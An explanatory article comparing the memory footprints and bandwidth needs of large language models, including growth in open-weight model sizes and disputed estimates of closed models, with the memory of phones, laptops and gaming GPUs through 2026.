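# Frontier model memory footprints against the memory of consumer devices

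## Why memory decides where a model can run

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It consists almost entirely of learned numbers, which must be in memory, close to the processor, for the model to run at useful speed. Some models are small enough for a consumer device, meaning a phone, a laptop or a desktop with a gaming graphics card (GPU). Others, including the most capable models at a given date, called frontier models, run only on the specialised machines in data centers. A company that serves a model from its own data center can monitor how people use it, change it or switch it off, but it cannot do any of these things with a copy that runs on someone else's laptop. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review of the chips that run such systems, expect frontier models to remain in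 data centers "for the foreseeable future". Whether their capabilities will also remain there is a separate question that requires some arithmetic.

### Parameters, tokens and the cost of rereading

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it has learned. Each one is a decimal number, such as 4.5689, the example in Hugging Face's guide *Optimizing your LLM in production*. A model's precision is the number of bits that store each parameter. A byte is eight bits, so a parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits.

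A language model takes in and produces text as tokens. *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip-research institute imec, describes tokens as chunks that may be words, parts of words, spaces or punctuation. The model produces one token, appends it to the text so far, and runs again to produce the next.

Each run multiplies the parameters by a numerical representation of the text. A conventional model uses every parameter in each run, so the processor has to read all of them from memory, and it uses each one for two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The processor doesn't have room to keep the parameters for the next token. According to *WaferLLM* (2025), a GPU typically has about 100 MB of memory on the chip itself, against 10 to 100 GB of weights, so by the time it reaches the model's last layer it has overwritten the first and has to load all the weights again for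 the next token. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) puts the traffic for a single token at 140 GB of weights and less than 1.4 GB of other data.

Processing the user's prompt takes fewer memory reads per token than generating output, because all of the prompt's tokens exist in advance and the processor can work on them in parallel, using each loaded parameter many times. Data centers make a similar saving on output by batching requests. *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) explains that one read of the weights can serve many users' requests at once. A laptop usually runs one conversation at a time, so each output token needs its own read of the weights.

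DRAM, the main working memory of computers and phones, holds the model's weights. On a graphics card, it sits beside the GPU and is called VRAM. Phones and many laptops instead have unified memory, a single pool that the processor and the graphics unit share. Data-center chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked DRAM. The two properties that matter for running a model are the memory's capacity and its bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second the processor can read from it.

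### What has to fit

The memory a model needs in order to run is its memory footprint:

**footprint = total parameters × bytes per parameter + key-value cache + working space**

The first term is usually the largest. The key-value cache is data the model keeps about the text it has already processed, so that it need not process all of it afresh for each new token. A model consists of a stack of layers, and in each layer several components called attention heads look back over the earlier text. For every token, they store two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Hence, for one conversation:

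**key-value cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens held × bytes per number**

Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits, its key-value cache takes 131,072 bytes per token, or 0.54 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens. At 128K tokens (131,072), roughly the length of a long novel, the cache takes 17.2 GB, more than the 16 GB of the weights at 16 bits. Older designs need a larger cache because they store keys and values for every attention head separately. *PackKV* (2025) reports 50 GB of cache against 14 GB of weights for a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama with 100,000 tokens of text. A model that fits comfortably when a chat begins can therefore run out of memory as the chat gets longer.

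Working space is the memory used for temporary results and the software that runs the model. Memory use can also peak while the model loads. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine-learning engineering, points out that a naive loader may briefly hold two copies of the weights, though reading them in pieces avoids this.

The table compares the memory needed just to hold the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model with the memory of three devices: a gaming GPU with 32 GB (the amount on NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090), a laptop with 16 GB, and a phone with 8 GB.

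| Precision | Weights | 32 GB gaming GPU | 16 GB laptop | 8 GB phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 60 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8 bits | 30 GB | 2 GB to spare | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 4 bits | 15 GB | 17 GB to spare | 1 GB to spare | Does not fit |

Neither of the two narrow fits holds once the other terms of the formula are counted. On the gaming card at 8 bits, the spare 2 GB has to hold the cache and the working space. If the cache of a 30-billion-parameter model is between those of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B in size, 2 GB is enough for 6,000 to 15,000 tokens, before counting the memory the software uses. Google publishes estimates for Gemma 4 31B, a model of nearly this size. With a 20% allowance for overhead, it needs 69.9 GB at 16 bits, 34.9 GB at 8 and 17.5 GB at 4, plus the cache. By these estimates, the 8-bit version does not fit on a 32 GB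 card, but the 4-bit version fits with a useful margin.

In practice the laptop has no spare gigabyte, because the operating system, the browser and everything else running on it share the same 16 GB. Phones have the same problem and less memory. Patel and Singh report that by 2026 flagship phones could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits. The weights of a model that size take up about 2 GB, a quarter of the memory of an 8 GB phone.

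The formula uses total parameters, even for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Google's example model has 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active, but all 26 billion must be in memory. Storing each parameter in fewer bits also lowers quality, which the table does not show.

### How fast it can run

A model that fits may still be too slow to use. Since the processor has to read the weights and the cache for each token, memory bandwidth sets a ceiling:

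**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

TechPowerUp's hardware database lists the NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition with a memory bandwidth of 1.79 TB per second. Dividing that by the 4-bit model's 15 GB gives a ceiling of 119 tokens per second, or about 60 at 8 bits. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) estimates that an ordinary desktop or server processor reads its main memory at about 50 GB per second, which would limit the same 4-bit model to 3.3 tokens per second, however much memory the machine had. Patel and Singh calculate a ceiling of 19 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on a flagship phone with a bandwidth of 77 GB per second.

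A faster processor would not raise these figures, because a model needs so little arithmetic for each byte loaded. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* calculates that an ordinary processor, which can do about a trillion operations per second, would need 20 operations per byte to use its full capacity. A 4-bit parameter occupies half a byte and needs two operations, or four per byte, so at least four fifths of the arithmetic capacity goes unused. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, found the same imbalance on five consumer devices, from a Raspberry Pi 5 hobby computer to an RTX 3090 gaming card. The devices needed between 9 and 38 operations per byte to use their full arithmetic capacity, and a 16-bit model requires about one.

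Long texts lower the maximum speed further, because the processor has to read the cache as well as the weights for each token. Llama 3 8B at 4 bits has 4 GB of weights, which limits an RTX 5090 to nearly 450 tokens per second. With a full 128K-token cache at 16 bits, the processor reads about 21 GB per token in total, and the limit drops to around 84 tokens per second.

Real systems run slower than the formula's maximum by varying amounts, and the formula is a better guide to slower memory than to the fastest. On an RTX 3090, *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) measured 63% of the maximum for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA data-center GPUs, one conversation at a time. In the main test, the slowest card, with 300 GB per second, reached 81% of its maximum, while the H100,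 with more than ten times the bandwidth, reached only 27%. Part of the shortfall comes from the fixed time a computer needs to launch each small step of the calculation, which takes up a larger share of the total when the steps are short. Removing most of that overhead made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the slowest card only 1.03 times as fast.

Chen's measurements also show that a smaller footprint does not always bring a proportional gain in speed. Going from 16 to 4 bits should cut the time per token to about a quarter. On the slowest card, one common software package cut it only from 62.3 to 59.4 milliseconds, while another, with routines written for that generation of chip, reached 17.4 milliseconds.

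Speculative decoding gets around this ceiling by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass, so a single read of the weights can yield more than one token. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the gain at up to twice the speed. That is useful, but a model limited to a few tokens per second would still be slow.

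Keeping part of a model on disk, called offloading, does not help much either. *LazyWeights* (2026) gives the time per token as the time to read the weights from memory plus the time to stream the missing part from storage. If the 30-billion-parameter model runs at 16 bits on the 32 GB card, at least 28 of its 60 GB have to come from disk for every token, and a fast consumer drive reads about 7 GB per second. Reading from memory then takes a thirtieth of a second per token and reading from disk takes four seconds, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 20 minutes. Epoch AI notes that 10 tokens per second, about human reading speed, was once considered fast enough, and that models which reason at length before answering have made even that standard obsolete. For practical purposes, then, a model fits on a device only if it fits in fast memory.

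### The same model or the same capability

Whether the largest current model fits on a consumer device is a separate question from how long it takes until a smaller model with the same capability fits. The footprint formula is enough to settle the first. The largest models reportedly have around a trillion parameters or more, and a trillion parameters at 4 bits take 500 GB, about sixteen times the memory of a 32 GB card. The answer to the second is the lag, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and its appearing in a model that fits a given device.

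GPT-4, OpenAI's frontier model of 2023, is probably too large for a consumer device, but a model small enough for one gaming card scored slightly higher on two measures a year later. GPT-4's size is not public. A common outside estimate is 1.8 trillion parameters, which would take 900 GB at 4 bits, the memory of about 28 gaming cards. The weights of Google's Gemma 2 27B, released in June 2024, take 13.5 GB at 4 bits. In a table compiled by Epoch AI, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 31% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 1,275 on LMArena, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Gemma 2 27B scores 36% and 1,286. If the estimate of GPT-4's size is right, Gemma achieved its scores with about 1/67 as many parameters.

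This evidence is weaker than it looks. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%, and we can learn little from a gap between 31 and 36. LMArena ratings reflect what voters like in ordinary conversations, and a large model's advantage may lie elsewhere. Epoch AI concluded from data running to August 2025 that models running on a single top gaming GPU can match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, but it warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks and that the real lag may be somewhat longer.

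A simplified model shows how the two questions connect. Suppose that the memory which a fixed capability needs shrinks by a constant factor each year, and that device memory grows by a constant factor each year. Then:

**lag in years = log(frontier footprint ÷ device memory) ÷ log(yearly shrinkage × yearly memory growth)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frontier model needs 16 times the device's memory, that the memory needed for a fixed capability falls fourfold a year, and that device memory stays constant. The frontier model's capabilities then reach the device after two years. If the next frontier model is twice as large, it is even further from fitting on the device, but its capabilities still arrive after two and a half years. Conversely, if frontier models stopped growing and small ones stopped improving, growth in device memory alone would eventually let the largest model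 run on the device, but no capability would arrive sooner than the hardware allowed.

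## How large the most capable models have become

In July 2024, the largest of the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had 405 billion parameters. By July 2026 the largest had 2.8 trillion, an increase of about 2.6 times a year. Typical flagship models grew more slowly, perhaps 1.6 times a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their most capable models, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction.

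### Disclosed sizes

In the table below, the figures up to July 2025 come from Epoch AI, and the GLM-5 figure comes from Raschka (2026), *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. The technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Kimi K3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) give the sizes of the models they describe, and DeepSeek's launch announcement (2026) gives the size of V4.1-Flash. The last two rows use company announcements as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, and Shivam (2026), in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

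| Date | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1.0 trillion | 32 billion |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 40 billion |
| June 2026 (report) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
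| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| August 2026 | A.X K2 | South Korean state-backed project | 688 billion | 33 billion |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.0 trillion | 52 billion |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion |

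Every model here except Llama 3.1 is a mixture of experts, so its total parameter count determines how much memory it needs and its active parameter count limits its speed. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would need seven gaming cards with 32 GB each, and those of Kimi K3 would need 44.

A model's active parameter count can change late in development. The preview of Mistral Large 4 described in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) had 49 billion active parameters, and the weights Mistral published three weeks later had 52 billion. Release dates are also slightly ambiguous. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that it published the weights on 27 July. The growth rates below use the later date.

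### How fast the sizes have grown

A yearly growth rate needs a first model and a last one, and the result depends heavily on which models one picks:

**yearly factor = (last size ÷ first size)^(1 ÷ years between them)**

| First model | Last model | Total growth | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion, July 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion, July 2022 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 16 | 2.0 |
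| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Kimi K3 alone accounts for much of the fast growth rate. Before its release, the largest Chinese models were DeepSeek V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, at 1.6 trillion parameters, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* (2026). Ending the calculation from Llama 3.1 a day before the K3 weights appeared would give growth of 2.0 times a year. Extending it to December 2026 gives 2.3, because the later releases in the table are all smaller than K3.

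The median describes the typical flagship better than the record does. Epoch AI's table includes seven developers that released open-weight models in the second half of 2024, and the median size of each developer's largest model is 390 billion parameters. For the five developers in the table above that released a model between July and December 2026, the median is 1 trillion, which means growth of 1.6 times a year.

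This second figure is probably too high, because the 2026 group includes no small developers. Raschka's survey of January and February 2026 releases suggests the same. It covers seven developers with large models, from StepFun's 196 billion parameters to the trillion of Moonshot AI and Ant Group, with a median of 400 billion. By that measure, typical size hardly changed between late 2024 and early 2026, then more than doubled within months. The jump reflects a change in the sample more than a change in what companies build.

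Mistral's largest open-weight model grew about eightfold between July 2024 and October 2026, or by a factor of 2.5 per year, while DeepSeek's newest model is smaller than the one it released in December 2024. Kimi K2's trillion parameters were exceptional in July 2025, but that size had become ordinary for a new flagship by the end of 2026.

Larger models may be on the way, but the evidence is thin. NDTV relays a Reuters report that the Chinese company MiniMax was developing a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, repeats a rumour from the technology publication The Information that DeepSeek is training a 2-trillion-parameter model and intends to reach 8 trillion later, with no date given. If the record parameter count kept growing 2.6 times a year from Kimi K3, it would pass 8 trillion around August 2027.

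### Estimating closed models from price and speed

Outsiders have two main ways of estimating the size of a closed model. The older one, inference economics, infers size from how fast a company serves its model and how much it charges. It runs the speed limit from the previous section backwards, so that an observed speed caps the number of active parameters:

**active parameters ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (tokens per second × bytes per parameter)**

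Price provides a similar limit. A company is unlikely to sell tokens for long at less than the cost of the hardware time they use, so a low price implies that each token requires little memory reading and arithmetic.

Each step requires guessing something the company keeps private, including which chips it uses, how many users' requests it processes together and at what precision it stores the parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the resulting uncertainty at a factor of two or more.

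Guesses about model size easily go wrong, and the errors can be measured for open-weight models because their true sizes are public. Amazon says that Ergo produces more than 400 tokens per second on its standard chips and up to 2,200 in a faster mode that adds a specialised chip. An outsider who saw only the faster speed and assumed the standard hardware would conclude that Ergo has about 10 billion active parameters, when it actually has 55 billion.

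Prices are no more reliable for estimating a model's size. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, while Amazon charges $3 for Ergo. If price were proportional to active parameters, this comparison would imply that K3 has 275 billion, but it has 104 billion. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash costs $0.60 at off-peak times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. It has about a sixth of K3's active parameters but costs a twenty-fifth as much.

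Even if we knew the exact number of active parameters, the memory footprint would be uncertain, because the total parameter count of the mixture-of-experts models in the table ranges from 18 to 35 times the active count.

### Estimating closed models from what they know

Li's own method estimates a model's total parameter count directly from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. A model cannot deduce the year a small museum opened from other facts, so it can answer correctly only if its parameters store the year. Earlier studies that Li cites estimate that a model can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that answers many such questions correctly must have many parameters.

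Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one example of that person's work. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from other sources.

Six reference models determine the tiers, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs in the fourth tier, for instance, if Qwen 3 235B answers it correctly and the smaller Qwen 3 32B does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer. A model's score is its average result across the seven tiers.

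To connect scores with sizes, Li put the questions to 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

**score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + constant**

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and the fitted line explains 91% of the variation (R² = 0.91). With this line, a closed model's score gives an estimate of its size. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicts the score better than the active count does (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), so the method estimates the total count, which is the one that matters for memory.

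Li tested the line by leaving out one open model at a time, refitting the line to the others and using it to estimate the missing model's size. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. A 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. The largest error was for an NVIDIA model with 70 billion parameters, for which the estimate was about 490 billion.

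For closed models Li reports bands, a selection of which follows.

| Closed model | Score | 90% band for total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 82.6% | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 80.5% | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 79.5% | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 76.6% | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5, reasoning mode (OpenAI) | 76.5% | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
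| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning mode (Anthropic) | 75.1% | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 61.9% | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

Each additional percentage point in the score raises the estimated parameter count by about 16%, and ten points raise it by a factor of four. Refusals can therefore lower the estimate substantially, because some models decline to answer when they are unsure, and a refusal scores zero even if the model knows the fact. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, against 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li also attributes the low figure for Opus 4.8 to refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds. The table omits the newest Gemini models because Gemini 3.1 Pro helped to define the tiers.

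The method's first version estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and that figure spread widely. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found two serious faults. At that stage Li deducted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess more, and so changed the slope of the fitted line. In addition, 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer on file. After correcting both faults, Sturb and LawrenceC got about 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5, and they warned readers not to trust that number either.

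Li replied with estimates for GPT-5.5 that ran from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and calibration models. He conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". His revised paper, the source of the table above, no longer penalises wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and gives ranges. The range for GPT-5.5 includes both the critics' figure and the original one.

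The R² of 0.91 gives limited assurance about the disputed estimates. It describes a fit across models that differ in size by a factor of more than ten thousand, and those estimates lie at the very top of that range. Li had only two calibration points at a trillion parameters or above, though Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon Ergo could now add three. Sturb and LawrenceC also found a scoring rule that fitted the open models slightly better than Li's original and gave much smaller estimates for the closed models, so a good fit does not settle how large the closed models are. In all the critics' tests, newer models still did no better on obscure facts than older models of the same size.

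These uncertainties don't change whether a frontier model fits on a consumer device. Even at the low end of its estimated range, GPT-5.5 would need 750 GB at 4 bits, the memory of 24 gaming cards. The uncertainties matter more for estimating how long it takes a frontier model's capability to reach a device. If the size needed for a given capability shrinks fourfold each year, as assumed in the earlier example, a 3.2-fold error in the frontier model's size shifts that date by ten months.

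### GPT-4, the case for shrinking, and renewed growth

Model sizes rose fastest before developers stopped publishing them. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. If the common estimate of 1.8 trillion is right, GPT-4 was about ten times the size of GPT-3 when it came out in March 2023. That estimate is very uncertain. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes how Epoch AI grades the figures in its model database, and a figure based on a detailed leak has a 90% interval from a tenth of its value to ten times its value.

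In late 2024, Epoch AI and others argued that frontier models had become smaller since GPT-4. Their main evidence was that newer models such as GPT-4o cost far less per token than GPT-4 and ran much faster. Li's scores are weak evidence for the same conclusion. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which suggests that GPT-4o has about two thirds as many parameters, but the difference is well within the method's error. Among open models, Meta followed its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.3, which had 70 billion.

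Lower prices and faster speeds are weak evidence that a model has fewer total parameters, because they reflect active parameters. A company that moved to a mixture of experts with a small active share could cut its prices without reducing the total. For example, DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, had 1.7 times the total parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took less than a tenth of the computation. GPT-4o may have been a smaller model, but lower prices alone could not establish that.

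Sizes then grew again, with the record among leading open models rising from 671 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters in 19 months. Moonshot AI claims in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that its models were the largest open ones for nine of the preceding twelve months.

Growth among closed models is harder to establish. GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72% on Li's questions without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which Li interprets as a real increase in size. He also compared the wrong answers of successive versions. Models that share weights often make the same mistake about an obscure fact, but consecutive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 almost never did, which suggests separate training runs. This comparison used only 11 to 48 questions per pair. Li's estimates do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, both of which beat Ergo in Amazon's own software-engineering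 test.

Larger models do not always perform better, even within one company. In September 2026 DeepSeek began sending all requests for its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, which has about a third as many parameters, until a larger successor is ready. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes the smaller model's performance as fully on par with V4-Pro's in DeepSeek's own tests, though on LongBench-V2, a test of long documents, V4-Pro scored 51.5 and V4.1-Flash 45.2. Mistral published results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, in which its own Mistral Large 4 scored 41%, V4.1-Flash 31% and the much larger Kimi K3 21%.

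### What limits size in a data center

The most obvious limit on model size is the memory of a group of linked chips. A model spread over many chips has to pass intermediate results between them for every token, so its operator wants them all in one group with very fast links, often a single server rack. Moonshot AI recommends such groups of at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) for Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis.

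The weights alone do not require so many GPUs. Mistral offers a compressed version of Large 4 that runs on four of NVIDIA's B200s. If that version stores the model's trillion parameters at 4 bits each, every GPU must have at least 125 GB of memory, and a group of 64 would have at least 8 TB. Kimi K3's weights would take up less than a fifth of that. At 4 bits, the rumoured 8-trillion-parameter model would need 4 TB, and by this estimate it would take a model of about 16 trillion parameters to fill the group's memory.

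Much of the remaining memory holds users' conversations. Tom's Hardware reports that the key-value cache of V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token, a quarter of the data-center memory that its predecessor's cache used. Even so, a thousand simultaneous conversations of a million tokens each would take 0.9 TB, more than three times the size of the model's weights at 4 bits. Operators can add chips to serve more users, which is not possible on a laptop.

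Cost probably limits model size more than memory does. Training is a one-time expense, and a company of moderate size can afford to train a trillion-parameter model. Franzen reports, for example, that Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 GPUs. Serving costs, however, recur with every token. V4.1-Flash activates 16 billion parameters per output token, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro, so it reads about a third as much memory. DeepSeek cites lower cost and higher speed among its reasons for phasing out V4-Pro.

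Training data may also become a limit on model size. Chinchilla, a 2022 model that DeepMind built to study how to divide a training budget between model size and data, used 20 tokens of text per parameter. Epoch AI lists 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, and 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, which came out a year later and is two and a half times as large. Kimi K2 therefore had 15.5 tokens per parameter, counting all its parameters. At Chinchilla's ratio, a model as large as Kimi K3 would need 56 trillion tokens.

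That shortage disappears if one counts only active parameters, since Kimi K2 had 484 tokens for each of those. Experiments are needed to settle which count matters. One remedy for a lack of text is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity: Mixtures-of-Experts Overfit More to Repeated Data* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts trained this way are more prone than conventional models to memorise the training text at the expense of performance on new text. This would make repetition less effective for the designs that now dominate the frontier. The experiments compared conventional models with mixtures of experts that had a similar number of active parameters and up to nine times the total. The largest had 8.5 billion parameters, about 1/330 of Kimi K3's total, so the result may not hold at the scale where developers would need to repeat text.

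## How much memory phones, laptops and gaming GPUs have

Most phones, laptops and gaming GPUs on sale in 2026 have between 4 and 16 GB of memory. Memory in typical devices has taken more than five years to double. It has grown faster in the best-equipped devices, which sell at prices few buyers pay. In 2026, a worldwide memory shortage led manufacturers to sell some devices with less memory than before.

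### Phones

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, forecasts that the average new phone in 2026 will have about 8.5 GB of memory, 10% more than in 2025 (*Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production*, 2026). Counterpoint Research put the average for phones sold in December 2025 at 8.4 GB (*Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025*), up from 7.4 GB a year earlier (MacTech, *Apple's average smartphone DRAM reached almost 10GB in December 2025*, 2026).

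The TrendForce and Counterpoint figures don't form one series. TrendForce's growth rate implies an average of 7.7 GB for 2025, well below Counterpoint's 8.4 GB, probably because Counterpoint's number covers only December, when many people buy new iPhones. Growth of 10% a year doubles memory in 7.3 years, and Counterpoint's 14% doubles it in 5.5 years.

Even this growth overstates how much more memory buyers are getting. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 2Q26* attributes the rising average to lower output of cheap phones and the disappearance of models with very little memory. Suppose a manufacturer makes ten phones, four with 4 GB, four with 8 GB and two with 12 GB. The average is 7.2 GB. If it stops making two of the 4 GB phones, the average rises 11% to 8 GB, although no phone has gained memory.

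Phone memory is flat or falling within each price class. The market-research firm TrendForce reported in May 2026 that 12 GB was becoming the norm for high-end phones while 16 GB was becoming less common, mid-range phones were going back to 8 GB, and entry-level models were settling at around 4 GB. It had predicted the return to 4 GB five months earlier, in *Memory Price Surge to Persist in 1Q26* (2025). *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, gives the example of a phone that would have had 12 GB a year earlier but might now have 8 GB at the same price.

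According to TMTPost's *Global Average Smartphone Memory Hits 8.4GB by December 2025* (2026), phones above $600 average around 11 GB by Counterpoint's estimate, and some flagships have 16 to 24 GB. The best-equipped phones of 2016 had 6 GB. A 24 GB phone could hold a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, whose weights take up 15 GB, but at the 77 GB per second that Patel and Singh give for a flagship phone, it could produce no more than five tokens per second.

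All these averages are for phones sold, and the phones in use are older. If people keep a phone for four years, the average phone in use is about two years old. At Counterpoint's growth rate, the average phone in use at the end of 2025 would have had about 6.5 GB.

### Laptops

The memory in ordinary laptops has roughly doubled in a decade. Apple made 8 GB standard on the 13-inch MacBook Air in 2016 and 16 GB in 2024. Microsoft requires at least 16 GB in Copilot+ PCs, its label for computers that can run some AI features locally.

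The monthly hardware survey of Steam, Valve's PC game store, shows how common each memory size is, though it counts laptops and desktops together and covers only people who play games. In the November 2025 survey (Steam, 2025), 41% of PCs had 16 GB of main memory, 37% had 32 GB and 12% had less than 16 GB. A year later, the shares with 16 and 32 GB had each changed by less than half a percentage point, according to *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Computers bought mainly for office work or school probably have less memory.

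The return of 8 GB laptops is still a forecast. Zuhair, in *You Might Soon See 8GB Laptops Everywhere*, reports that TrendForce expects more mid-range laptops to have 8 GB. TrendForce was more cautious in its own December 2025 release. It called lower specifications or higher prices inevitable for consumer notebooks in the medium and long term, but added that makers of budget notebooks cannot cut memory quickly, because the processor and operating system need a certain amount. In February 2026, IDC also expected base PC models to come with less memory. Upgrades have become expensive too, and Zuhair reports that Dell was charging $550 to go from 16 to 32 GB.

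Halving a laptop's memory more than halves the room for a language model. If the operating system and other programs take 5 GB, a 16 GB laptop has 11 GB left and an 8 GB laptop has 3 GB. At 4 bits per parameter, 3 GB holds 6 billion parameters, with nothing left for the key-value cache.

The best laptops have far more memory than typical ones. The MacBook Pro's maximum rose from 16 GB in 2016 to 128 GB of unified memory in 2023. Apple's 2016 limit was unusually low. Some workstation laptops could already take 64 GB, although their GPUs had only a few gigabytes of their own fast memory.

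### Gaming GPUs

NVIDIA's most expensive gaming cards have roughly tripled their VRAM since 2017, while its popular mid-range cards have gained very little. The table compares the flagship of each generation with the card whose model number ends in 60.

| GeForce generation | First cards | Flagship | Flagship VRAM | VRAM of the "60" card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 series | 2016 | GTX 1080 Ti | 11 GB | 6 GB |
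| 20 series | 2018 | RTX 2080 Ti | 11 GB | 6 GB |
| 30 series | 2020 | RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 12 GB |
| 40 series | 2022 | RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 8 GB |
| 50 series | 2025 | RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 8 GB |

Part of the jump in 2020 came from a change in the product range. Until then, NVIDIA had sold its largest consumer cards under the separate name Titan, and the Titan RTX of 2018 already had 24 GB. The maximum grew by only a third in the six years after that card.

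Few gaming PCs have a flagship GPU. In Steam's November 2025 survey, the most common amount of VRAM was 8 GB, at 33% of PCs, and the average was about 8.4 GB. Only 11% had 16 GB or more, and 0.6% had 32 GB. The RTX 5090 was in 0.34% of PCs, while the GTX 1060, a mid-range card from 2016, was in 1.8%.

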